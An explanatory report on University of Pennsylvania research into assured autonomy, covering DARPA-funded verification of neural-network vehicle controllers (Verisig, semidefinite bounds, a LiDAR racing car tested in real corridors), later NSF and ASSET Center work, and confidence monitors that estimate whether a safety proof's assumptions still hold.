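# University of Pennsylvania research on assured autonomy and safe learning-enabled systems

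## What is Penn's assured autonomy research, and who has carried it out?

Assured autonomy is the branch of engineering that tries to show, with evidence, that a machine will act safely without a human operator. Computer scientists and control engineers at the University of Pennsylvania have worked on it since about 2018, mostly for cars, drones, underwater vehicles and household robots that use machine learning for part of their control. Some of their methods prove a system safe before anyone uses it. Others monitor the system in operation to detect when the proof stops applying. A third group, called shields, replaces a learned policy's action when that action could lead to an unsafe state.

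Much of the early work came out of a contract with DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has partly funded later work. Many of the researchers now also belong to the ASSET Center, which Penn founded in 2022.

### Why ordinary certification does not fit

Engineers normally establish the safety of a critical machine by writing down what it should do, following a strict design process and testing the result against the specification. In civil aviation, for example, certification rests on the idea that engineers completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation, according to Collins Aerospace, a member of another team in the DARPA program.

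That procedure doesn't work for a learning-enabled component, meaning a part of a system whose behaviour came from data. Vanderbilt Institute for Software Integrated Systems' *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* gives the example of a lane follower, a neural network that learns to steer from camera images paired with what a human driver did. Nobody wrote down what a lane is, so there is no readable specification to check the network against, and a low average error in training is little evidence of how it will steer on a road unlike the training roads.

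DARPA (2017) argued that showing statistically that a machine's accident rate is comparable to a human operator's would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. Simulation reduces the number of trials but gives little confidence about rare events with severe consequences, which matter most here.

### The basic terms, on a small car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) worked with a small racing car that drives itself down corridors with right-angle turns. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along up to 1,081 rays. A neural network, the learning-enabled component, turns these distances into a steering angle. Because the network alone chooses the action, it is also the policy, or controller.

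The thing under control is the plant, which equations of motion describe. For the car, once one ignores a small sideways slip, they are

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \quad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \quad \dot v = -c_a v + c_a c_m(u - c_h), \quad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{l_f + l_r}\tan\delta$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give the position, $v$ the speed, $\theta$ the heading, $u$ the throttle and $\delta$ the steering angle. $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear, and the other constants describe the motor. The researchers fixed the throttle at 16, so the network can steer the car but cannot brake. With their measured values $c_m = 0.2$ and $c_h = 4$, the speed settles at $0.2 \times (16 - 4) = 2.4$ metres per second.

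The controller and plant form a closed loop. Steering changes the heading, which changes the distances, which change the next steering command, and this repeats ten times a second. Safety is a property of the whole loop, because a network whose outputs each look reasonable can still begin a turn too late to avoid the wall.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The car earned 10 points for each step without a crash and lost 100 points for a crash. Except in turns, it lost 0.05 times the square of its steering input. This penalty favours smooth driving, which is also easier to verify.

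The distance the sensor measures along a ray follows a smooth formula while the ray hits the same wall, but switches to a different formula when the ray passes a corner. A model that combines continuous motion with such switches is a hybrid system.

To prove the car safe, the researchers assumed it could start anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide and used reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach, in this case over seven seconds. The proof succeeds if no state in the set puts the car within 0.3 metres of a wall. No algorithm can compute such sets exactly for every hybrid system, so the tools compute sets that are somewhat too large. A failed proof therefore does not mean that the car will crash.

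A successful verification holds only under verification assumptions, which are conditions on the starting state, the dynamics or the sensors. The car must start inside the strip, move as the equations prescribe and receive true distances. Real corridors contain reflective surfaces that can bounce a sensor's ray and produce a false distance. The researchers traced crashes of the real car to such readings. These crashes are an example of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a system behaves in its model and in the world.

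### What DARPA asked for

DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy program in August 2017. The program's description, *Assured Autonomy*, centers on "continual assurance", in which engineers provisionally establish safety and correct function at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance in operation as the system and its surroundings change. The usual practice assumes that a system stops learning once it is in service. DARPA also wanted publicly available tools that would work across different kinds of machine learning, and chose military air, land and underwater vehicles as test problems.

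DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three sets of trials at the end of the 18-month first phase. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on an aircraft taxiing along an airfield. Their software detected an obstacle and steered around it, and when someone obscured the camera, it stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle, for which it built a verified method of separating ground from obstacles in LiDAR data. Penn and Vanderbilt University worked with Northrop Grumman on the underwater trials.

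The program was still running in June 2022, when DARPA solicited proposals for a successor. The solicitation, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), credits Assured Autonomy with verification tools, monitors, recovery strategies and a framework for structured safety arguments. It also describes remaining problems. Engineers could repair a defective network only by retraining it, with no guarantee that this would remove the defect. A vehicle that keeps falling back on its recovery behaviour stays safe but may not finish its mission.

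### Penn's project

DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory supported Penn's share, a project under contract FA8750-18-C-0090. Penn Engineering's *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists Insup Lee as principal investigator and Rajeev Alur, Manfred Morari, George Pappas, Oleg Sokolsky and James Weimer as the other Penn faculty. Nicola Bezzo led the participating group at the University of Virginia. The project was based in Penn's real-time systems group and PRECISE, the centre for embedded and cyber-physical systems that Lee directs.

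Osbert Bastani, who led Penn's work on shielding, is not on the personnel list. The ASSET Center and a later NSF grant connect him with Alur, but that does not mean his shielding papers came from the DARPA contract.

"Static" in the project's title refers to analysis before the vehicle runs, and "dynamic" refers to checks while it runs. The central idea is to prove at design time that the vehicle is safe if certain assumptions hold, then use runtime monitors to check those assumptions. Checking safety during operation, and stepping in when a check fails, is generally called runtime assurance.

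The proof shows that the vehicle is safe if the assumptions hold. When an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, and the vehicle may crash or may carry on without trouble. A monitor of assumptions will therefore sometimes raise an alarm when the vehicle is in no danger, and it will do so more often the narrower the assumptions are. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) add in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* that once the guarantee has lapsed, the vehicle can hardly compute a new one on the spot, because verification takes too much computation. It can instead switch to a backup controller, carry out a recovery manoeuvre or ask a person for help.

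Around this idea the project grew several lines of work:

- Verisig, a tool for proving closed loops with neural-network controllers safe, along with a separate method that bounds a network's outputs by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation.
- Confidence monitors, which estimate the probability that an assumption holds, and statistical tests for data that differ from the training data.
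- Assurance cases, structured arguments for a system's safety, that take in evidence gathered during operation.
- SPECTRL, a language in which a user states a task such as "reach the target and avoid the obstacle", and a compiler derives the reward for reinforcement learning. In the group's experiments it solved a number of control tasks with a probability of at least 94%.
- Mission planning with formal guarantees for a robot that has no complete map.

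### The trials with Northrop Grumman

The underwater task was to inspect infrastructure on the seafloor. The vehicle had to follow a set path without having seen a map or layout of the area, with learned components supporting its perception and control. DARPA's program manager, Sandeep Neema, said the setting is hard because everything moves slowly, missions take a long time, and navigation, sensing and communication all work poorly under water.

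According to DARPA, the vehicle needed much less time and energy for the test mission than before. Operators could give it basic guidance instead of detailed, multi-step instructions, and it completed in one mission what would previously have taken several.

These are gains in efficiency, but the program was about safety. DARPA's account doesn't give the number of runs or a failure rate, and it doesn't separate Penn's contribution from Vanderbilt's. The one tool it names for this trial, a design toolchain called ALC, is Vanderbilt's. Neema said that important work remained before any of the program's technologies would be eligible for real-world use. The measured results on underwater safety come from simulation, where Ruchkin and colleagues later tested their monitors on a pipeline-inspection task derived from the DARPA problem. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a survey,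 still uses the cable- and pipe-following vehicle as one of its reference examples.

### The ASSET Center

Penn Engineering founded the ASSET Center ("AI-enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy") in the summer of 2022, well over two years after the first DARPA trials, with Alur as its first director. It covers much more than vehicles. In its founding statement, *About ASSET*, the center promised seed money for joint projects across machine learning, programming languages, language processing and robotics, and made medicine the first area of application.

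The university writer Melissa Pappas (2023) reported in *Penn Engineering's ASSET Center* that the center had more than 40 faculty members and 50 students by November 2023. Its first annual symposium, held a month earlier, focused on health care and drew over 100 participants. In 2024 the center gave seed grants to six projects on trustworthy AI in medicine. As of July 2026 Penn Engineering's *AI-enabled Systems* page still listed Alur as director, though elsewhere the university uses the title "Founding Director".

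The doctoral fellowships that Amazon Web Services funds give a rough measure of how much of this research concerns autonomy. The company provided $840,000 for twelve students in each of 2025 and 2026. Four of the fellows the ASSET Center presented in 2025 worked on robots, vehicles or similar systems. Vivian Lin was building a predictive safety monitor for autonomous vehicles, Christopher Watson studied safe reinforcement learning for long robotic tasks, Thomas Zhang studied learning methods for safety-critical dynamical systems, and Arjun Krishna studied the resources that robots' policies consume. None of the center's twelve project descriptions for 2026 mentions a vehicle or a physical robot. Those fellows work on uncertainty in language models, software agents, health records and databases.

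The fellowships are only a sample of Penn's research in this area, and the older line of work continues alongside them. In *Distribution Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee and Lin (2025) presented NSF-funded work on monitoring a vehicle's safety when its surroundings no longer resemble its training data. They found that monitoring the safety property directly is less conservative than raising an alarm at every such shift.

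### The National Science Foundation program

The largest later source of public money covered here is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, a partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two fiscal years. Applicants had to define safety for the whole system in plain English, state what they assumed about the environment for the system to be safe, and explain how they would test the claim. For the larger grants, of up to $1.5 million, the tests had to include an actual learning-enabled system.

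In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, two of them involving Penn. Alur leads the larger of the two, SpecsRL, with Bastani, Dinesh Jayaraman and Eric Wong. Work began in October 2023, and the test case is a robot that cooks pasta and sets a table. Under the plan described in the ASSET Center's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, a user specifies the task in a logical language and supplies visual examples of what the words mean, such as pouring water without spilling it. The robot then learns the task and checks its work as it goes. The researchers also construct laboratory situations meant to trigger any failure that could happen in a home, then do a final evaluation in a mock kitchen on campus.

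Nikolai Matni and George Pappas developed the other project, which Penn shares with Berkeley. It deals with systems that must keep learning in unknown environments, where collecting useful data can itself be risky.

In February 2025 ASSET hosted a workshop that also served as the meeting of the program's investigators. The resulting report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), with Alur as first author, recommends making safety a primary goal in the design of learning algorithms, alongside accuracy. It calls for languages that can express what safety means in a given context, rigorous measures of uncertainty, better runtime monitors and realistic shared benchmarks. It argues that the subject particularly suits publicly funded academic research because companies find it hard to earn money from safety. One of the four working groups dealt with attacks on language models and AI agents, a topic outside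 the grant program, whose rules had excluded defence against adversaries.

The report describes limitations of the methods that Penn's groups use. Formal verification gives guarantees but scales badly and often cannot handle properties that have no mathematical form. Probabilistic guarantees scale better but can miss rare events, and they depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice. Runtime monitors lack ground truth because a vehicle on the road has no independent record of what its camera should have detected. Participants also worried that exaggerating the worst case could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

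## Can a neural-network controller be proved safe before it is used?

A neural-network controller can be proved safe before it is used if the system is small and has an accurate mathematical model. Between 2018 and 2021, the Penn group proved that several network-controlled systems, including a quadrotor and the racing car, were safe in its models. Some of the same controllers repeatedly crashed the real car because its laser sensor did not behave as the proofs assumed.

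### Why a proof about the network is not enough

Before Penn's work, tools could already prove that a neural network's outputs stay within certain limits for a given range of inputs. These tools analyzed the network on its own and worked on networks with several layers and a few hundred neurons per layer.

Facts about a network's output alone rarely establish whether a vehicle is safe. The last step of the racing car's network scales its output to between −15 and 15 degrees, so it is easy to prove that the network never steers harder than that. The car can still hit a wall, because its safety depends on how the network, the car and its surroundings interact.

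The remedy is to add the plant to the calculation, which was difficult because existing tools treated a network as a set of piecewise-linear constraints, and the equations of most vehicles contain sines, cosines and products of variables that don't fit this form. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019) instead rewrote the network in the same mathematical form as the plant. Their preprint (2018) described this as the first method to verify a closed loop with a neural-network controller. The published version omits that sentence, and two other groups presented methods for similar problems at the same conference in April 2019.

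### How Verisig works

Verisig handles networks whose neurons use a smooth function such as the sigmoid. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $x$ and outputs

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. The sigmoid has a convenient property: its slope depends only on its own value, $\sigma' = \sigma(1 - \sigma)$. It is therefore the solution of a simple differential equation, the kind of object that reachability tools for physical systems already handle.

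To use this, the researchers introduced an artificial time $t$ and the function $g(t, x) = \sigma(tx)$. At $t = 0$ its value is 0.5, whatever $x$ is. From there it changes according to

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial t} = x\,g\,(1 - g)$$

and at $t = 1$ it equals $\sigma(x)$, the neuron's output. Following the equation for one unit of artificial time is the same as evaluating the neuron. For a whole set of possible inputs, it gives the set of possible outputs.

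Each layer of the network becomes one mode of a hybrid system. Within a mode, the layer's neurons all start at 0.5 and evolve together until $t = 1$. The system then jumps to the next mode, computes the new weighted sums, resets every neuron to 0.5 and restarts the artificial clock. A network with $L$ layers of $N$ neurons each becomes a hybrid system with $L + 1$ modes and $2N$ continuous variables, not counting the clock and the output.

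This system is then joined to the plant. The plant runs for one control period, its clock stops while the network's modes run, and it continues under the new command. Flow*, an existing reachability tool, then analyzes the combined model. It represents a set of states by a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. These intervals tend to grow from step to step, and if they grow too much, the proof fails even when the system is safe.

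The paper works through a network with two inputs and two neurons. The first input lies between 2 and 3, the second between 1 and 2, and the output is

$$u = 3\,\sigma(0.3y_1 + 0.2y_2 + 0.1) + 5\,\sigma(0.1y_1 + 0.5y_2 + 0.2)$$

All the weights are positive and the sigmoid only increases, so the smallest inputs give the smallest output. Both weighted sums are then 0.9, both neurons rise from 0.5 to 0.711, and the output is $8 \times 0.711 \approx 5.69$. With the largest inputs, the sums are 1.4 and 1.5, the neurons reach 0.802 and 0.818, and the output is about 6.49. The hybrid system has exactly this output range in its last mode. The tool is needed for trained networks because their weights have mixed signs, so the extremes can't be read off this way.

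Ivanov and colleagues also showed that an algorithm can, in principle, always determine what a sigmoid network with one hidden layer can output, under mild conditions. The same is true of deeper networks if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. In practice they used Flow*'s approximations, whose running time grew in proportion to the number of layers. A competing method based on integer programming was faster on small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth.

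### Mountain Car and a quadrotor

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gather speed. It earns 100 points for reaching the top, and at every step it loses 0.1 times the square of its acceleration command. By convention, a policy has solved the task if it averages at least 90 points over 100 trials.

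The researchers then tried to prove a stronger property, that the controller scores at least 90 points from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They split this range into 13 subintervals because the network behaves very differently at the two ends and the error intervals would otherwise grow too large. Verisig proved the property for 12 of them, in roughly 8 to 24 minutes each.

The proof failed for starting positions between −0.6 and −0.59. It could have failed only because the computed sets were too loose, so the researchers looked for a real failure and found one. Starting at −0.6, the car scored 88. It reached the top, which is the only way to earn points, but spent too much effort. The researchers suspected that few training runs had started in that interval. If so, retraining there would be a sensible repair.

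The second test was a quadrotor following a planned path between obstacles. Its network imitated a controller that solves an optimisation problem, and selected one of eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust. The quadrotor could start anywhere in a square 10 centimetres wide. Verisig proved that over 30 steps it stays within 0.32 metres of its plan along each axis, which is close enough to avoid the obstacles. The researchers had to divide the square into 16 parts, each of which took between 11 and 59 minutes to verify. The proof was difficult because wherever Verisig could not determine which of the eight actions the network would select, it had to follow every possible one.

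### The racing car

In both of these cases the network received a few exact numbers, such as position and speed. The racing car's network receives laser distances instead. The racing-car study, published in April 2020, was meant to find where the method stops working. The property was the one described earlier, that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, which is long enough to take one turn and get about halfway down the next corridor.

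Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers that each read 21 laser rays. They used two learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3, and networks with two layers of either 64 or 128 neurons. They divided the 20-centimetre starting strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide and tried to verify each one. Where that failed, they tried widths of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres, and gave up if a proof at the smallest width took over ten hours.

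Ten of the twelve controllers passed. All six trained with TD3 passed with half-centimetre pieces. Of the six trained with DDPG, one passed at that size, three needed smaller pieces and two never passed. A controller that needs small pieces is sensitive, meaning its path changes a lot when its starting point changes slightly.

Verifying a single piece took between one and six and a half hours on average, depending on the controller. Only about 10% of that time was spent on the network, and most went on the plant and the sensor. Near a corner, where a ray may hit one wall or another, the tool has to follow each case separately, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays. With 41 rays, the researchers verified nearly all of one controller's 100 pieces but had to stop 2 after 24 hours. The tool could not handle the larger 41-ray network or either of the 61-ray networks,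 and a full scan has 1,081 rays.

### The same controllers on a real car

The researchers then tested all twelve 21-ray controllers on the physical car, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model. Each controller made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with the corridor left as it was. The table gives the number of runs without a crash, added up from the individual results.

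| Controllers | Reflective surfaces covered | Corridor unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| 2 not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

One verified controller crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified corridor. One of the two that had failed verification was safe in eight.

Neither result contradicts the mathematics, since a failed proof doesn't predict a crash and a successful proof applies only to runs in which the car receives true distances. When a ray is lost to a reflection, the sensor detects no obstacle in that direction, and the network steers as if the corridor were open there. The covers did not remove every reflection, and the remaining ones caused the crashes in the covered corridor.

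It is harder to tell how well the proofs predicted safe behaviour in real driving. Ivanov and colleagues concluded that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when few rays were reflected. The sensor model was accurate under those conditions, with over 90% of the unreflected rays they measured coming within 5 centimetres of its prediction. But the two controllers without a proof did as well in the covered corridor as the ten with one, and two controllers are too few for a comparison.

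The learning algorithm made a clearer difference. In the unmodified corridor, the TD3 controllers were safe in 50 of 60 runs and the DDPG controllers in 22 of 60, although the two groups performed almost equally when the surfaces were covered. All six TD3 controllers had passed verification without smaller pieces, but only one of the six DDPG controllers had. Controllers that are easier to verify may therefore also be safer when an assumption fails, though a comparison of only two algorithms can't separate this from other effects of the training.

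The researchers reproduced the failures in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn. Four of the controllers then stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs, and the two weakest were also the two weakest on the real car. The researchers tried to train a controller that tolerates missing rays but did not succeed with the algorithms they had. The remaining option is to detect bad readings while the car drives, which is what the project's monitors are for.

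### Bounding a network with semidefinite programming

Another part of the DARPA project went back to studying the network by itself, to find tighter limits on its outputs. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, replaced each neuron with quadratic conditions that its input and output always satisfy. For the common ReLU neuron, which outputs $y = \max(0, x)$, the conditions are $y \ge 0$, $y \ge x$ and $y(y - x) = 0$.

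The method gives weights to these conditions and to similar ones that describe the permitted inputs, and collects them in matrices. The network is safe if some choice of weights makes

$$M_{\text{in}}(P) + M_{\text{mid}}(Q) + M_{\text{out}}(S) \preceq 0$$

where $P$ contains the weights for the inputs, $Q$ those for the neurons, and $S$ encodes the safety requirement. The symbol $\preceq 0$ means that the quadratic expression belonging to the matrix is never positive. For any permitted input the first two terms contribute at least zero, so the third can contribute at most zero, which is the safety requirement. Finding the weights is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve.

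On random networks with two hidden layers, the true maximum output averaged 2.04. The semidefinite method gave an upper bound of 2.52, compared with 7.62 for a much faster method based on linear programming. At five layers, the two bounds were 219 and 3,005. The semidefinite method takes more computing time because the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons if it relates every pair of neurons. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) later used the network's layered structure to handle deeper networks without losing accuracy.

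The method works on closed loops only when the plant is simple. Fazlyab and colleagues applied it to a two-variable linear system and found an invariant set, a region the system never leaves, in which both variables stay within 0.65 of zero. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) extended it to linear plants whose equations change over time and demonstrated it on a quadrotor. Verisig can handle nonlinear plants, but its calculations are looser and slower.

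### Faster proofs and longer tracks

Verisig's main weakness was the growth of its error intervals. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) addressed this in two ways. Before each layer, it rotated the computed set to line up with the coordinate axes, because a box drawn around a tilted shape contains a lot of empty space. When the error interval became a significant part of the set, it replaced the whole set with a slightly larger one that had no separate error term, which the tool could track more precisely.

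The new version verified 16 of 17 networks across ten test problems. On one half-centimetre piece of the racing-car problem, the time fell from about 14.5 hours to about 57 minutes. Little of this speedup came from using 40 processor cores instead of one, since a single core took about 61 minutes. The new version also verified a Mountain Car network with 200 neurons per layer on which the original tool had failed.

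A faster tool still proves safety only for a fixed length of time on a known track. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) removed that restriction by dividing the track into five kinds of segment: straight, two right-angle turns and two sharper turns. They proved that a car entering any segment within a certain small range of positions, headings and speeds gets through without crashing and leaves within a range acceptable for entering a segment of any kind. The proof therefore covers every track built from these segments. Because straights can have any length above a minimum, the researchers used an inductive argument to show that the car keeps returning to the same range on them.

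The car's only information about which segment it is in comes from its laser distance measurements, so further networks predict the segment and select the controller. These predictions are sometimes wrong, particularly far from a turn. The proof accounts for these errors because it covers the car's behaviour with the prediction networks included.

The model still had 21 rays, and verifying it took a lot of computation. Each of the four turns required 1,000 separate proofs, which took 6 to 12 hours each on average. The proofs would take about 36,500 hours, or about four years, if run one after another. A shield avoids this preparation but requires calculations while the robot moves.

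### What the tools could handle by 2026

Other groups soon built tools that outperformed the early ones. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) reported the first successful analysis of every problem in an annual competition for such tools. *POLAR-Express* (2023) was faster and produced tighter sets than six rivals. By 2026 an engineer could also use a general-purpose network verifier. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to treat the controller and plant as one computation, bound its result for a single time step, and repeat. A survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), describes large approximation errors as a frequent problem of the early approaches and lists several maintained packages that now cover neural networks.

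Size is still a difficulty. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) reports that large networks are hard to verify even without a plant, partly because the algorithms need so much memory. Closed-loop studies still use small plants. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), Le, McCandless and colleagues extended Taylor models to controllers that run an optimisation at every step. Their examples were a quadrotor confined to a plane, with six state variables, and a pole balanced on a cart, with four, both over five seconds. Even for the cart, the formula for one optimisation step has more than 31,000 terms in its numerator. Ivanov, who led the Verisig work and has since moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, is a co-author of the 2026 paper.

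*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that Verisig and similar tools can't be applied directly to a controller that takes camera images. A proof needs a formula for the camera image at each position, and even with one, errors build up as a set of images passes through the network. The paper's method replaces the camera with a second network trained to generate the image from the vehicle's state. The proof then depends on how closely the generated images match the camera's.

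Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) did without an exact sensor model in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. The work was led by Ivanov and Ivan Ruchkin, who had both worked on the Penn project. A network estimates a few quantities, such as the car's position, from the sensor data. The researchers then measure the error in these estimates on recorded runs and use a bound on that error in the reachability analysis.

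The bound comes from conformal prediction, which in its simplest form only requires sorting recorded errors. With 99 of them, a new error from the same source has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest. A vehicle needs a limit that holds over a whole run, but a single worst-case limit would make the computed sets very large. The researchers set different limits for different regions of the state space, since reflections, for instance, occur mainly at particular angles to a wall. On Mountain Car with camera images and on a laser-guided racing car, this gave significantly smaller sets than an earlier method whose limits varied with time.

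In this study, a conventional controller drove the racing car, and the neural network only estimated the car's state. The guarantee is also weaker than Verisig's, because it allows a small chance of failure and assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones. But the recordings can include reflected rays, whereas the 2020 proof held only if there were none.

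## How can a vehicle tell that its safety proof no longer applies?

The Penn group's main answer was to have the vehicle estimate, during operation, the probability that each of its safety proof's assumptions still holds, and combine these probabilities into one number. The vehicle can't check the assumptions directly because they depend on facts that its sensors measure imperfectly or not at all, such as its true position. In simulation, the combined estimate distinguished safe moments from unsafe ones fairly well. Some of the same researchers have since tried to predict safety violations directly, without relying on a proof.

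A more common approach is to raise an alarm when the input looks unlike the training data, but such an alarm has no clear connection to safety. Ruchkin and colleagues note, for example, that it is unclear how much an unusual image of a stop sign undermines a proof that the car will not collide. The network may handle the image correctly, and the car may stay safe even if the network makes a mistake.

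### Confidence composition

Ruchkin and colleagues named their framework CoCo, for confidence composition. It starts at design time with a proof whose assumptions are explicit. Engineers divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes, use simulation to discard the unsafe ones and try to verify the rest. The verified boxes together form the proof's assumption. The engineers then split this assumption into parts that a program can monitor and join them with a logical formula.

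The formula is useful because some assumptions matter only part of the time. The position paper behind CoCo, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, lists six assumptions for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Three must always hold: the vehicle is in a state from which the proof succeeded, it moves as the model predicts, and its distance and heading relative to the pipeline are accurate within a bound. The other three concern the obstacle detector. While it detects nothing, the only relevant error is a missed obstacle, so the proof needs

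$$A_{\text{state}} \wedge A_{\text{motion}} \wedge A_{\text{pipeline}} \wedge A_{\text{none missed}}$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Once it detects an obstacle, two other assumptions replace the last one: the obstacle is real, and its measured distance is roughly right. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the missed and false obstacles, but the explanation beside it is clear.) Requiring all six assumptions all the time would make the confidence needlessly low.

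The second step is to build a confidence monitor for each assumption. The group monitored the underwater vehicle's state with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses of the vehicle's distance and heading, moves each one forward with the model, and gives more weight to those that match the sensor readings. The confidence is the share of the total weight held by guesses inside the verified region.

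They monitored the motion model with a tool from *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021). The tool takes the last few observations and tries random values for the model's unknown parameters. If any value reproduces the observations within a tolerance $\epsilon$, the model fits them. If a value misses by a larger amount $m$, nearby values must miss too, because the model's output can change at most $L$ times as fast as its parameters. This lets the tool rule out every value within $(m - \epsilon)/L$ of the one it tried. For example, a miss of 0.5 with a tolerance of 0.1 and $L = 2$ rules out everything within 0.2. If none of the values tried fits, the tool makes a conservative estimate of the share of the parameter space it has ruled out and reports that as its confidence that the model is wrong.

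That share is not a probability, so the output needs calibration against recorded runs. CoCo uses Platt scaling, which replaces a monitor's output $m$ with

$$m' = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(c\,\log\frac{m}{1-m} + d\right)}$$

and chooses $c$ and $d$ to match how often the assumption actually held. Engineers can set a weight that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. In the third step, CoCo combines the calibrated outputs according to the formula. For two assumptions that must both hold, the simplest choice is to multiply them.

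### Measuring calibration

CoCo uses three measures of how far a monitor's output $M$ is from the true probability of an assumption $A$:

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|P(A \mid M) - M\big|$$

$$\text{MCE} = \max_p \big|P(A \mid M = p) - p\big|$$

$$\text{CCE} = \max_p \big[p - P(A \mid M = p)\big]$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a monitor's output and how often the assumption holds, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest such gap. The conservative calibration error (CCE), which the paper introduced, counts only overconfidence. If a monitor outputs 0.9 and the assumption holds in 70% of such moments, the gap of 0.2 counts in all three measures. If the assumption holds in 98% of those moments, the gap of 0.08 counts in the ECE and MCE but not in the CCE.

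The third measure treats false alarms and missed alarms differently because a false alarm may interrupt the mission, while a missed alarm leaves the vehicle in danger with no warning.

### From assumptions to safety

A well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the assumptions hold is a good estimate of safety only under further conditions, the most important being that failed assumptions usually lead to real failures. Let $e_1$ be an upper bound on the chance that the vehicle stays safe when its behaviour falls outside the model, and $e_2$ an upper bound on the chance that it stays safe when its behaviour fits the model but violates the assumptions. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that if the combined monitor has an expected calibration error of at most $e_3$ for the assumptions, its error for actual safety is at most $e_1 + e_2 + e_3$.

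A monitor can avoid overestimating the chance that the vehicle is safe by not overestimating the chance that the proof's assumptions hold. The proof guarantees safety whenever those assumptions hold, so the vehicle is safe at least as often as they do.

The racing car shows how the main condition can fail. Its verified controllers often drove through the reflective corridor without crashing, so a monitor whose confidence fell to zero whenever the car lost a laser ray would probably have raised many false alarms there.

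### Testing the independence assumption

Suppose two assumptions must both hold, and well-calibrated monitors give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The product is 0.72 and the plain average is 0.85. Out of 100 such moments, the first assumption fails in 10 and the second in 20. Both hold in 80 moments if all 10 failures of the first coincide with failures of the second, and in 70 if none do. The true probability that both hold is therefore between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on how often the failures coincide.

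The average is too high in every case. The product is exact if the assumptions are independent. Otherwise it is at most 0.02 too high or 0.08 too low. When the assumptions tend to fail together because of a shared cause, such as murky water, the product is too low, which is an error on the safe side.

Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. This is true when only one assumption has to hold, as with two redundant sensors. If the sensors fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, assuming independence gives a probability of $1 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.98$ that at least one works, but a shared cause of failure can lower the true probability to 0.90. When both assumptions must hold, the claim is backwards, because a shared cause of failure makes the independence estimate conservative.

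Independence matters little in this example because both confidences are high. If both were 0.5, their product would be 0.25, but the true joint probability could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

### The experiments

Ruchkin and colleagues tested CoCo in two simulations. In one, a modified Mountain Car, the car had to reach the top within 110 steps, with noisy measurements and one of two slopes. One assumption was that the proof had succeeded for the car's combination of starting position and sensor noise. The other was that the car moved as the model with the gentler slope predicts. The researchers collected 2,002 runs with 196,449 monitor readings.

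The underwater vehicle approached a pipeline and had to turn sharply to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. One assumption covered the vehicle's distance and heading, and the other covered its motion. Each run had a 33% chance that a fin would stick and limit how well the vehicle could turn. This test had only 194 runs and 3,880 readings.

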